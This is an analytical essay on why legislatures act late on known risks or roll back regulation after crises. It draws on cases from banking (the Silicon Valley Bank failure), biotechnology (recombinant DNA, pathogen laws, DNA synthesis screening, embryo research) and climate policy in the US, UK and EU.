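The older rules were stricter, but they might not have saved the bank. Another $14 billion would have covered about a tenth of the withdrawals customers made or the bank expected. Under the older capital rule, the bank's ratio would have been 10.4%, still well above the minimum, because the rule would have counted losses on only some of the securities.

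This comparison is unfair to the older rules if they would have prevented the run. A bank required to publish its liquidity ratio every quarter might have held more cash, and one facing stress tests from 2020 might have bought fewer long-term securities. It might instead have stayed small enough to avoid the rules. According to the Federal Reserve's review, as reported in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made it more resilient.

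The higher asset threshold is the best-known part of the rollback, but it explains only some of the difference. Under the older rules, the bank would have been subject to the full liquidity rule and the stricter capital rule because it had more than $10 billion of foreign exposure. Regulators replaced that foreign exposure test in 2019. The Federal Reserve found that the bank would have met a reduced version of the liquidity rule. The asset threshold matters more for the stress tests, which the older rules required of any bank with $50 billion in assets.

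Even those tests might have missed the danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) notes that the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, whereas rising rates caused much of Silicon Valley Bank's trouble. Signature Bank is a poor example of the rollback's effects, because it had no holding company and most of the stricter rules would not have applied to it anyway.

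Supervisors also had warnings they did not use. Silicon Valley Bank did not hold enough cash to pass its own liquidity tests. An outside review found that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. The review attributed the delay to a culture of risk aversion and unclear authority, and said the 2018 changes had not caused it. Supervisors had sent the bank 54 formal demands for improvement since 2019, but none addressed its central financial risks, as The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons* reports.

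Those findings are about why supervisors were slow, so they do not contradict the calculation that the rules had become weaker. The disagreement is also political. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's own review in 2023, used it to call for stronger regulation. Michelle Bowman, who released the outside review in September 2026, wants to revise the rules for large banks and raise fixed asset thresholds to reflect inflation and growth. The law firm Davis Polk interprets a separate report by the Federal Reserve's inspector general as blaming the 2018 changes for weaker supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

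The rollback probably left the bank less able to survive a run, but the evidence does not show that keeping the older rules would have saved it. Poor management and slow supervision were more direct causes of its failure.

The failure created little pressure to reverse the law. Days later, the law's Republican and Democratic sponsors in the Senate still supported it (Roland, 2023, *US regulators to take on mid-size bank rules after SVB failure*). In July 2026 the House voted 270 to 155 to loosen other banking rules (PYMNTS, 2026, *House Approves Relaxed Regulations for Community Banks*). That bill then faced the usual 60-vote threshold in the Senate (Williams, 2026, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*). The response was probably weak partly because the government guaranteed all deposits at the failed banks. The guarantee prevented wider panic, but it also meant that there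 were few ordinary customers with lost savings to campaign for a stricter law.

### The regulatory sine curve

John Coffee thinks this kind of retreat is normal. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), he describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which regulation rises after a crisis and then declines. Once public anger fades, the financial industry regains the advantage that Olson's theory would predict. Agencies then write weaker rules and enforce them less, and eventually Congress cuts back the statute.

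Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces the cycle back to Britain's South Sea Bubble of 1720, when shares in a trading company soared and collapsed. Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which restricted the formation of companies, in June 1720, before the collapse, so the Act was not the angry reaction to the crash that Coffee describes. He also notes that the South Sea Company supported the Act to suppress competitors, which makes it a better example of an industry using regulation for its own ends.

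The American cases fit the theory better, although the timing varies greatly. The laws of the 1930s stayed largely intact until the 1980s, and Congress repealed the main restrictions of the Glass-Steagall Act in 1999. The Dodd-Frank Act began to weaken within a few years, and by 2018 regulators had still not adopted the rules on bankers' incentive pay that it called for. Because the cycle can take eight years or fifty, the theory gives some indication of the direction of change but is of little use for predicting when it will happen.

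Coffee suggests that the older laws lasted because the crash of 1929 produced more vivid villains, whose conduct matched what the reforms prohibited. After 2008 the public was angry about bailouts, but few people cared about the exact size at which a bank needs closer supervision. The industry could also promise that looser rules would mean easier credit, which most people want. If he is right, the visibility of a harm affects how long a law survives as well as whether it passes.

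Coffee writes that Europe reformed more slowly after 2008 but did not retreat in the same way, partly because no single party can win control of the whole European Union. This fits the view that veto points delay both passing laws and repealing them.

Romano rejects the sine curve because her word counts mostly keep rising. The largest dip came in the late 1990s, and the count passed its previous peak within three years of the low point. However, these figures cannot settle the dispute, because a rulebook can grow longer while some of its most important protections weaken. For example, raising a statute's threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion exempts many banks without removing a single "shall" or "must". Romano's data also end in 2015, before that change.

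### Whether laws passed after a crisis are good laws

Romano's objection to hurried laws matters more because she thinks their mistakes tend to persist. Veto points make the laws hard to change, and large banks may stop resisting expensive rules because smaller rivals find them even harder to afford. She quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, describing regulation as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business. Legislatures could reduce this danger by letting agencies settle the details after the facts are clearer. But Romano found no statistically significant difference between crisis-driven and other laws in how much discretion they gave agencies, though she could compare only 20 laws.

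Coffee accepts that hurried laws contain mistakes but thinks later changes usually remove them quickly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals, led to audits of companies' internal controls. The audits proved too costly for smaller companies, and regulators relaxed the requirement in 2006. Congress exempted many newer companies in 2012.

That example supports Coffee, but the correction worked because the companies had a strong reason to complain. They would also have complained about a useful rule if it cost them enough. Coffee himself says the original $50 billion threshold was probably too low and $250 billion may be too high, so lobbying can overcorrect a mistake.

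Romano does not claim that stricter regulation is generally a mistake, and her figures could not show that it is. She counts restrictive words, which measures how much a law requires but not how much harm it prevents. The case against laws passed after crises therefore rests more on how Congress makes them than on evidence that they have worked badly.

There is better evidence that such laws focus on the last disaster. After 2008, regulators worried about banks that relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets, so one of the new liquidity rules treated most deposits as a stable source of money. Silicon Valley Bank failed because its depositors withdrew their money. The new liquidity rules did not apply to the bank, and the Congressional Research Service doubts that they were well designed to catch its problems.

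After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US federal government reorganised much of its emergency management around terrorism. The Scholars Strategy Network's profile of the political scientist Thomas A. Birkland links this shift to the loss of disaster-management capacity that Hurricane Katrina exposed four years later.

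## Case histories from biotechnology

Biotechnology has produced too few laws and disasters for a count like Romano's of banking statutes, so most of the evidence comes from individual cases. Around 1977, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on genetic engineering, and none became law. Congress later passed three laws on dangerous pathogens, each within a year of a frightening event. It is now considering bills on the sale of synthetic DNA, which has not yet caused a disaster.

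### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. When biologists learned to do this in the early 1970s, some worried that bacteria carrying the new combinations might escape and cause disease. In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* that July. According to Time's *Doomsday*, in it they asked researchers to postpone the types of experiment that seemed most dangerous, including those with animal tumour viruses.

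Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated risk.

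The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one. They also required "biological containment", the use of weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). NIH could withdraw grants from scientists who broke the rules, but it had no power over private companies.

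*Germ line gene editing* recounts Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy "in private". In late 1975, he introduced a bill with two Republican co-sponsors.

The dispute became local in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments at the second-highest level of containment. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend such work while a board of eight citizens studied the question. In February 1977 the city council overruled Vellucci and let the research go ahead under rules that Time described as only slightly stricter than NIH's. The ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away, since the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

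### Why the bills failed

By the spring of 1977 almost everyone expected a federal law on recombinant DNA research, and the Environmental Law Reporter described its scope and strictness as the remaining questions. A committee of federal agencies had also concluded that new legislation was necessary. The NIH applied its guidelines through the process for awarding grants, so to extend them to companies Congress would have to create powers of inspection and enforcement.

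At first many researchers wanted a law too. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that they urged Congress to set uniform national rules because they feared that local rules would conflict. But Kennedy's Senate bill went much further than they had hoped. It would have created a national commission of eleven members, six of them non-biologists. Harlyn Halvorson, president of the American Society for Microbiology, campaigned against the bill's main provisions.

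Scientists were also changing their minds about the danger. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, which is hostile to the regulators, reports that by April 1977 Berg and several others who had first raised the alarm thought they had greatly overstated the danger. In June, 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter to Congress opposing the Kennedy bill. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that the legislation was advancing just as some of the people who had first inspired it lost their fear. In September, Kennedy withdrew his support for the strict version.

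A milder law was still possible, but its supporters disagreed about whether it should override local rules. Harvard wanted it to override rules such as those in Cambridge. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the university dropped its support for a House bill when an amendment weakened this provision. The committee chairman, Harley Staggers, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement, in which congressional aides found errors. A third version restored the strong override and got through committee in 1978, but Kennedy's bill still had no strong override. Neither chamber passed a bill before that Congress ended.

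This history supports the view that concentrated opponents can defeat a law whose benefits are spread across many people, although the opponents here were mainly universities and scientists rather than an industry. They also supplied most of the expertise. But lobbying alone does not explain the outcome well, because the same people had been asking for a law a few months earlier. They lost interest once Cambridge had settled for moderate rules and new evidence made the research look safer. Because the NIH guidelines already covered most of the work, Congress could also decline to act without leaving that work uncontrolled.

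Britain regulated private laboratories without a new statute. In 1978 ministers used their powers under a general workplace-safety law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, to require laboratories to notify the authorities of genetic manipulation. Because Parliament had already given them broad powers, ministers avoided the argument that defeated the American bills.

### What the missing disaster proves

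The epidemics that people feared in 1974 never came. Opponents of early legislation can fairly say that a strict law in 1977 would have imposed heavy burdens for little benefit. NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978 and kept relaxing them as evidence accumulated, whereas changing a statute would probably have required another Act. A cumbersome licensing system might also have delayed human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria, which American regulators had approved by 1982.

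Most of the experiments were probably never very dangerous. Laboratories went on doing them in enormous numbers after NIH loosened the guidelines, and the harm still did not appear. That makes it hard to believe the claim, sometimes made by supporters of precaution, that the guidelines had prevented it. We can conclude less about the riskiest work, which stayed under tighter control.

The original pause is easier to justify. Nobody could have known in 1974 that the work was safe, and a seven-month delay was reasonable to find out more. The guidelines were also easy to revise, so they resemble the inexpensive, correctable decisions that Collingridge recommended. They worked partly because few laboratories could do the research and most of those depended on public money.

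The organisers of the Asilomar conference left deliberate misuse off the agenda. Congress took up that danger twenty years later, in response to a particular incident.

### Pathogen laws after 1995 and 2001

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with links to white supremacist groups, bought plague bacteria from a commercial supplier. Nobody was hurt. Because owning the bacteria was legal, prosecutors could charge him only with fraud in obtaining them. In April 1996 Congress required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, now called select agents, and to regulate their transfer between laboratories.

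The provision was a small part of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which was mainly a response to the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. Harris's purchase led to the section on pathogens, but the Act probably passed largely because of the bombing. The section also stayed close to the incident, covering the sending and receiving of listed agents but letting laboratories that already had them keep them without telling anyone.

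In 1999, the Justice Department asked Congress to restrict possession of dangerous biological agents. Congress did so only after anthrax letters were sent to journalists and senators in September and October 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law three weeks after the first death, made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful justification and barred certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from having select agents. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 required laboratories to register the select agents they held and the government to vet the people with access. Its final version passed the House 425 to 1 and the Senate 98 to 0.

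These votes contrast sharply with 1978, but comparing 1999 with 2001 is more informative because the gap in the law and the basic remedy were the same in both years. The anthrax letters changed how much attention Congress paid to the gap, as the theory of focusing events would predict.

Congress acted late, given that it had both a warning and a workable rule, but there is little evidence that acting earlier would have reduced the harm from the anthrax letters. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory, sent them. A scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, a possession law in 1999 would probably not have stopped Ivins, because it would have allowed scientists like him to keep working with anthrax.

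The agencies could at least adjust the rules afterwards. In 2012 they used their delegated powers to add reliability checks for staff who work with the most dangerous agents. These checks addressed the insider problem more directly.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can now order synthetic DNA from companies or make it themselves on benchtop machines. Screening means checking whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening is a good test of whether governments can act before harm, because no known attack has involved synthetic DNA. Concern about AI-assisted biological risk has made the subject more urgent.

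The American government began with voluntary guidance, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), which asked suppliers to check their customers and look for sequences from select agents. *Double-Edged DNA*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, defended this approach, arguing that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when technology moves on. The objection is reasonable, but the voluntary guidance was also slow to change. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government did not finalise a revision until 2023.

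In April 2024 the White House went further with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed it, according to the federal preparedness agency ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the White House science office to ask what had happened to it.

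The replacement policy appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the policy's main requirements. Researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with tools tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

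*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, says that Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thought screening necessary but also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, because those also help against natural pandemics.

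Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the policy relies on federal funding, so it does not bind privately funded buyers. A later president can also rewrite it, as happened to its predecessor. Only Congress can extend the duty to the whole market and make it harder to undo.

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in the U.S. Senate in January, would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for everyone who sells American customers synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. The department would audit suppliers and update the rules at least every two years, and a company that broke them could face a $750,000 penalty. The regular updates partly address the worry that regulation cannot keep up with the technology.

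A House bill, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is much milder. In *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, the House Science Committee promotes it as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation", through voluntary standards. The bill got as far as the House floor, where its manager used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote, according to the Congressional Record. A stricter House bill, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026).

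| Measure | Whom it binds, or would bind | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and their suppliers | Issued 5 November 2026; full effect in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 (Cotton and Klobuchar) | All sellers to American customers | Referred to Senate committee, January 2026 |
| H.R. 10197 | Sellers of synthetic DNA | Referred to House committee, August 2026 |
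| H.R. 3029 | Nobody, since its standards are voluntary | Scheduled for the House floor, July 2026 |
| UK screening guidance | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Published October 2024; ministers considering a law, August 2026 |
| European Biotech Act | Suppliers of certain high-risk products and benchtop machines | Commission proposal, before Parliament and Council |

Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends. NTI is already asking sponsors to combine the two stricter bills for the next Congress.

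The delay is interesting because the industry wants a law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. DNA companies that already screen must compete with others that save money by not screening. Concentrated costs are therefore a weak explanation for the lack of a statute. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says the subject has support from both parties but lists congressional gridlock and limits on jurisdiction among the difficulties. Party leaders also give biotechnology low priority, which probably adds to the delay.

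Industry support also calls for some caution. Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Screening may also not remain the best safeguard. Monrad and colleagues (2026), who are leading advocates of screening, say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that they would give it lower priority if technical change made it less reliable. A statute that fixed today's screening method in detail would be harder to change than their plans.

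The United Kingdom still relies on voluntary guidance, the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. A later government policy paper described the added risk from wider access to synthetic DNA as possibly "small". Ministers may since have become more worried. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August they were considering new legislation on biological weapons or an amendment to existing law. A British government faces few veto points, so its view of the risk explains the two years of voluntary guidance better than procedure does.

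The European Commission has proposed binding screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, as part of a European Biotech Act (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). In the proposal, which the Council of the EU has published, the Commission objects to "divergent or absent national rules", so the proposal is partly about having a single market. Most of the Act is meant to help the biotechnology industry, which gives governments other reasons to pass it. The Act was still a proposal in April 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* (2026) reports progress on a companion law about genetically modified micro-organisms, but the screening duties are in the main regulation.

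RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares the EU's three options: voluntary guidance, conditions on public funding and purchasing, and a mandatory rule. Since 2010, the United States has tried the first two in turn but has not yet adopted a mandatory rule.

### An early law on human embryos

The British Parliament did pass an early law on a different biological technology. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. Its 1984 report proposed a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos for research beyond 14 days.

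Parliament took another six years to act. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the authority and adopted the 14-day limit. It came twelve years after the first IVF birth, but a licensing system was already in place when the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996 and the isolation of human embryonic stem cells in 1998 raised new questions.

The threat of a harsher law helped Britain regulate embryo research. In 1985 the House of Commons gave preliminary approval, by 238 votes to 66, to Enoch Powell's bill to stop the research. The bill ran out of time, but it gave scientists a strong reason to support regulation as the alternative to a ban. They campaigned for the research, and two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme that showed how a statutory one might work. American biologists had supported regulation for a similar reason in early 1977, when they feared local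 bans, but withdrew their support when the danger passed.

The Warnock committee had also given Parliament a clear limit to vote on. The government found time for the bill and let members vote according to conscience, so neither party had to defend a position that divided it. The Commons approved embryo research up to 14 days by 364 votes to 193.

This is encouraging evidence that a legislature can deal with a technology before its main effects arrive, but the issue differed from a catastrophic risk in two ways. Members disagreed mostly about the moral status of an embryo, which they could judge without estimating the chance of a disaster. Patients who wanted treatment could also explain how a ban would harm them, whereas nobody can yet identify the people a DNA-screening law would save.

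In November 2001 a judge ruled that the 1990 Act's definition of an embryo did not cover one made by cloning. Less than three weeks later, Parliament passed a separate ban on reproductive cloning. Higher courts later disagreed with the ruling, but the ban was already in place by then. A gap in an early law is a smaller problem in a country that can close it this quickly.

Congress can also act early. In December 2015 it attached a clause to a spending law that prevented regulators from considering trials of embryos with deliberately altered genes, three years before the first known birth of gene-edited babies, in China. *Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* (2017) criticizes the clause for cutting short a national conversation about the science. The clause was easy to pass because it was a few lines in a bill needed to keep the government running. It also created no agency and cost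 the existing industry very little.

### Choosing the cases

Congress has regulated biology without an alarming event and has not always regulated after one, although recombinant DNA, pathogens and DNA screening together seem to show that such events determine whether it acts. The embryo clause of 2015 did not follow an alarming event. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon deliberately made 751 people ill with salmonella. Congress did not respond with controls on who could buy pathogens, although the attack did far more harm than Harris's purchase eleven years later.

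Almost any theory can be made to fit the evidence if its defenders have enough freedom to reclassify cases. To defend this pattern, they could argue that the Oregon attack was too local to count as a focusing event, or that the embryo clause was not really regulation. Whether the 1990 Act was "early" similarly depends on the technology considered, since the word fits better for cloning than for IVF.

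Case histories are better for testing explanations than for measuring how often something happens. The dates and votes show, for example, that Congress had a proposal to restrict possession of pathogens before 2001, and that industry opposition is not the only reason a law on DNA screening has not passed. But case histories cannot be used to estimate what share of serious warnings legislatures ignore, because most warnings that led to nothing are missing from the record.

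*Germ-Line Editing and Congressional Reaction* reduces the problem somewhat by comparing how Congress responded to four scientific breakthroughs (recombinant DNA, IVF, cloning and stem cells), whether or not it passed a law. But all four were prominent, and none led to a catastrophe. Researchers could draw a fairer sample by listing every biological hazard that a national academy of sciences raised in, say, the 1980s, before checking which ones led to a law, which did harm and which were forgotten.

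## Case histories from climate change

Climate change is a good test of whether legislatures act late because they are unaware of a danger. Scientists were warning the US Congress about fossil fuels and the climate before 1970, but Congress passed no major climate statute until 2022, and it cut back much of that statute three years later. The British Parliament, which had access to the same science, set a binding limit on emissions in 2008.

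### What Congress knew

Scientists first raised climate change with American policymakers in the 1950s, according to *Climate Change in Congressional Hearings* (Johnson, 2016). In 1965 the president's science advisers warned that burning fossil fuels would increase temperatures, melt polar ice and raise sea levels. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970 Part I* (Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues, 2023) shows that such warnings reached the lawmakers who wrote the Act. Senator Edmund Muskie, the Act's chief advocate, told the Senate that unchecked air pollution would "threaten irreversible atmospheric and climatic changes".

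Congress mostly responded by asking for more information. Coppess (2022), in *Climate Change and the Farm Bill*, lists a long committee report in 1976 and hearings or symposia in 1979, 1980 and 1981. A 1978 law set up a national climate programme but did not limit emissions.

During the severe drought in the summer of 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told senators that he could link global warming to the greenhouse effect with "a high degree of confidence". In August President Reagan signed a $3.9 billion relief bill for farmers. The next year the Senate passed a bill on climate and agriculture by unanimous consent, but the House did not act on it. Part of it survived in the 1990 farm bill, as a small climate programme in the Department of Agriculture and limited research. Congress therefore provided billions of dollars in relief but did very little about prevention. Healy and Malhotra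 later found the same pattern in federal disaster spending.

A legislator in 1970 who knew that carbon dioxide warms the planet could reasonably have waited for better estimates of how much. This reason for waiting was weaker after 1979, when a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming. By 1992 the reason was hard to believe, because the Senate that year approved a United Nations convention under which rich countries aimed to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

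Workable rules also existed by then. Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark had introduced carbon taxes, and in 1990 Congress had capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations and let companies trade permits to emit it. Ignorance therefore explains some of the delay before the 1980s but little of the delay afterwards. Some members of Congress may still have been sincerely unsure, partly because, as Johnson found, industry had been disputing the science since the 1960s.

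Legislators objected more openly to the cost of cutting emissions. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world, so even a legislature that accepts the science has a reason to wait for other countries to act.

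### The Waxman-Markey bill

Congress came closest to setting a national emissions limit in 2009. A bill by Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey would have capped greenhouse gases from most of the economy and made companies hold a tradable permit for each tonne. The cap would have fallen to 17% below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. The House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against.

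The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cap would cost the average household about $175 a year in 2020. Coal companies and heavy users of coal power faced much larger losses, so the sponsors agreed to give away most of the early permits. This fits Olson's theory of concentrated costs, which implies that sponsors will get a bill through by compensating the best-organised losers first.

The Senate never voted on the bill. Democrats and their allies held 60 seats for part of that Congress, but several came from states that depended on coal or heavy industry. The three-fifths threshold was an obstacle that senators had partly chosen. In April 2009, 67 of them, including many Democrats, voted against letting an emissions cap pass through the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Party leaders also gave most of their time to health care.

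The Deepwater Horizon oil spill then made agreement harder. In early 2010 three senators were drafting a compromise that offered more offshore drilling in return for limits on carbon. The rig exploded that April, causing the largest marine oil spill in American history, and coastal senators would no longer accept the drilling. Although the Exxon Valdez spill had ended a deadlock over oil pollution law, this spill helped create one because the available bill no longer matched the public mood. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, abandoned the effort in July.

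The 2010 elections gave members a reason not to try again. Rick Boucher, a Democrat who had represented a Virginia coal district for 28 years, had negotiated concessions for coal and voted for the bill. His opponent campaigned against that vote and won. Boucher's vote was easy to trace, as Arnold's theory requires, but Democrats lost 63 House seats that year, so he might have lost anyway.

### From a cap to tax credits

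The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories making clean-energy equipment, rather than capping emissions. The official estimate for all its energy and climate measures was roughly $370 billion over ten years. Coppess puts its spending on farm conservation at about $19 billion. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie and every Republican opposed.

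The Democrats could do this through budget reconciliation, the procedure for tax and spending bills that senators had ruled out using for an emissions cap in 2009. Under the Byrd rule, senators can strike out a provision of a reconciliation bill if its effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. A tax credit passes that test easily, while an emissions limit for power stations would probably fail it.

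Procedure explains only part of the choice, because a carbon tax raises money and would also have qualified. Democrats chose credits over a tax because the recipients of credits are grateful and no one obviously loses. They also dropped a plan to pay utilities that added clean power quickly and charge those that did not, after Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia opposed it. With only 50 Democrats in the Senate, any one of them could block a measure that the procedure allowed. The main exception to the Act's reliance on subsidies was a fee on excess methane from oil and gas operations.

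Supporters hoped the money would protect the law, since spending, unlike a rule, creates businesses and workers who want it to continue. German renewable subsidies had worked this way. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research, reports that they created 338,500 jobs, more than there were in coal, and that the businesses and workers who benefited helped defend the subsidies through the state governments. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter supporting the American energy credits.

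Almost all of them voted in July for the tax law that cut the credits. The law ended the credits for electric cars bought after September 2025 and for home solar spending after December 2025. Wind and solar farms that start construction after 4 July 2026 can qualify only if they are running by the end of 2027. Congress also postponed the methane fee until 2034. Credits for nuclear power and battery storage were cut less, so the protection had some value.

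The cuts also passed the Senate through reconciliation, again by 51 to 50 with the vice president breaking the tie. A law that bypasses a veto point when it passes is not protected by that veto point later. The credits had also existed for only three years, whereas German renewable subsidies had decades to build support. Many of the companies that might have lobbied for the credits were still building their American factories.

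### The endangerment finding

Congress had not written a statute to limit greenhouse gases, so federal limits depended on the Clean Air Act of 1970. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Act's definition of air pollution covered these gases. In response, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally determined in 2009 that greenhouse gases from vehicles contribute to pollution that endangers public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for most federal greenhouse gas regulation.

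On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded its greenhouse gas endangerment finding and repealed all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to the law firm Jackson Walker's analysis, *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding, Repeals All Vehicle GHG Standards*, the administration avoided a debate about climate science by arguing that the Clean Air Act did not authorize the agency to regulate these emissions. The repeal therefore did not depend on the claim that too little was known, which had been the usual argument for delay forty years earlier.

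The agency also said the standards were futile. It concluded that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have only a trivial effect on global temperature, according to Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards*. Those vehicles emit roughly 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. Nearly every source of emissions is small compared with the total, so the same reasoning would justify leaving almost all of them unregulated.

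Twenty-four states sued over the repeal in March, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, and other challengers have brought their own cases. The repeal took effect on 20 April. On 5 October a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington refused a request from young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal during the litigation, according to *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026). The repeal therefore remains in force while the cases continue, and Davis Polk expects them to reach the Supreme Court.

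Rules for power stations have changed even more often. The EPA issued one set in 2015, a weaker one in 2019 and a stricter one in 2024. The Supreme Court rejected the approach of the 2015 rules in 2022. In September 2026 the agency repealed much of the 2024 version, including all its requirements for existing plants, effective 16 November. According to National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules*, some standards for new plants remain, but the EPA has proposed removing those too.

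Delegation let the government act on climate change without a new law, but the next government could undo that work the same way. The 2022 ruling weakened the old statute as a basis for regulation by requiring clear authority from Congress for decisions of "vast economic and political significance". Oreskes and colleagues argue that their history should help meet this test, because the lawmakers who wrote the Act knew about carbon dioxide. They make a good case that the lawmakers knew, but this does not show that those lawmakers decided to let an agency reshape the power industry because of it.

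If the Supreme Court rules that the Clean Air Act does not cover climate change, a future president could not restore the finding unless Congress passed a new law. That law would need Republican votes in the Senate and might still face a veto.

### The UK Climate Change Act

The House of Commons gave final approval to the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3 in October 2008, in the middle of a banking crisis. Friends of the Earth had campaigned for such a law, and the Conservative leader, David Cameron, had taken up the cause to change his party's image. Labour did not want to look less committed. When two parties compete for the same voters, they can pass a law quickly, at least while both think those voters want it.

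The Act was also unusually easy to vote for because it did not specify who would pay. It committed the government to cutting emissions to at least 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. Parliament raised the target to 100%, or "net zero", in 2019, which means that any remaining emissions must be offset, for example by planting trees. Decisions about boilers, cars and power stations came later, in other laws.

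The Act connects the distant target with present policy by requiring a series of carbon budgets, each limiting total emissions over five years. The government must set a budget about twelve years ahead, with Parliament's approval. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the size of each budget and reports on progress every year. Ministers may reject this recommendation but must explain why.

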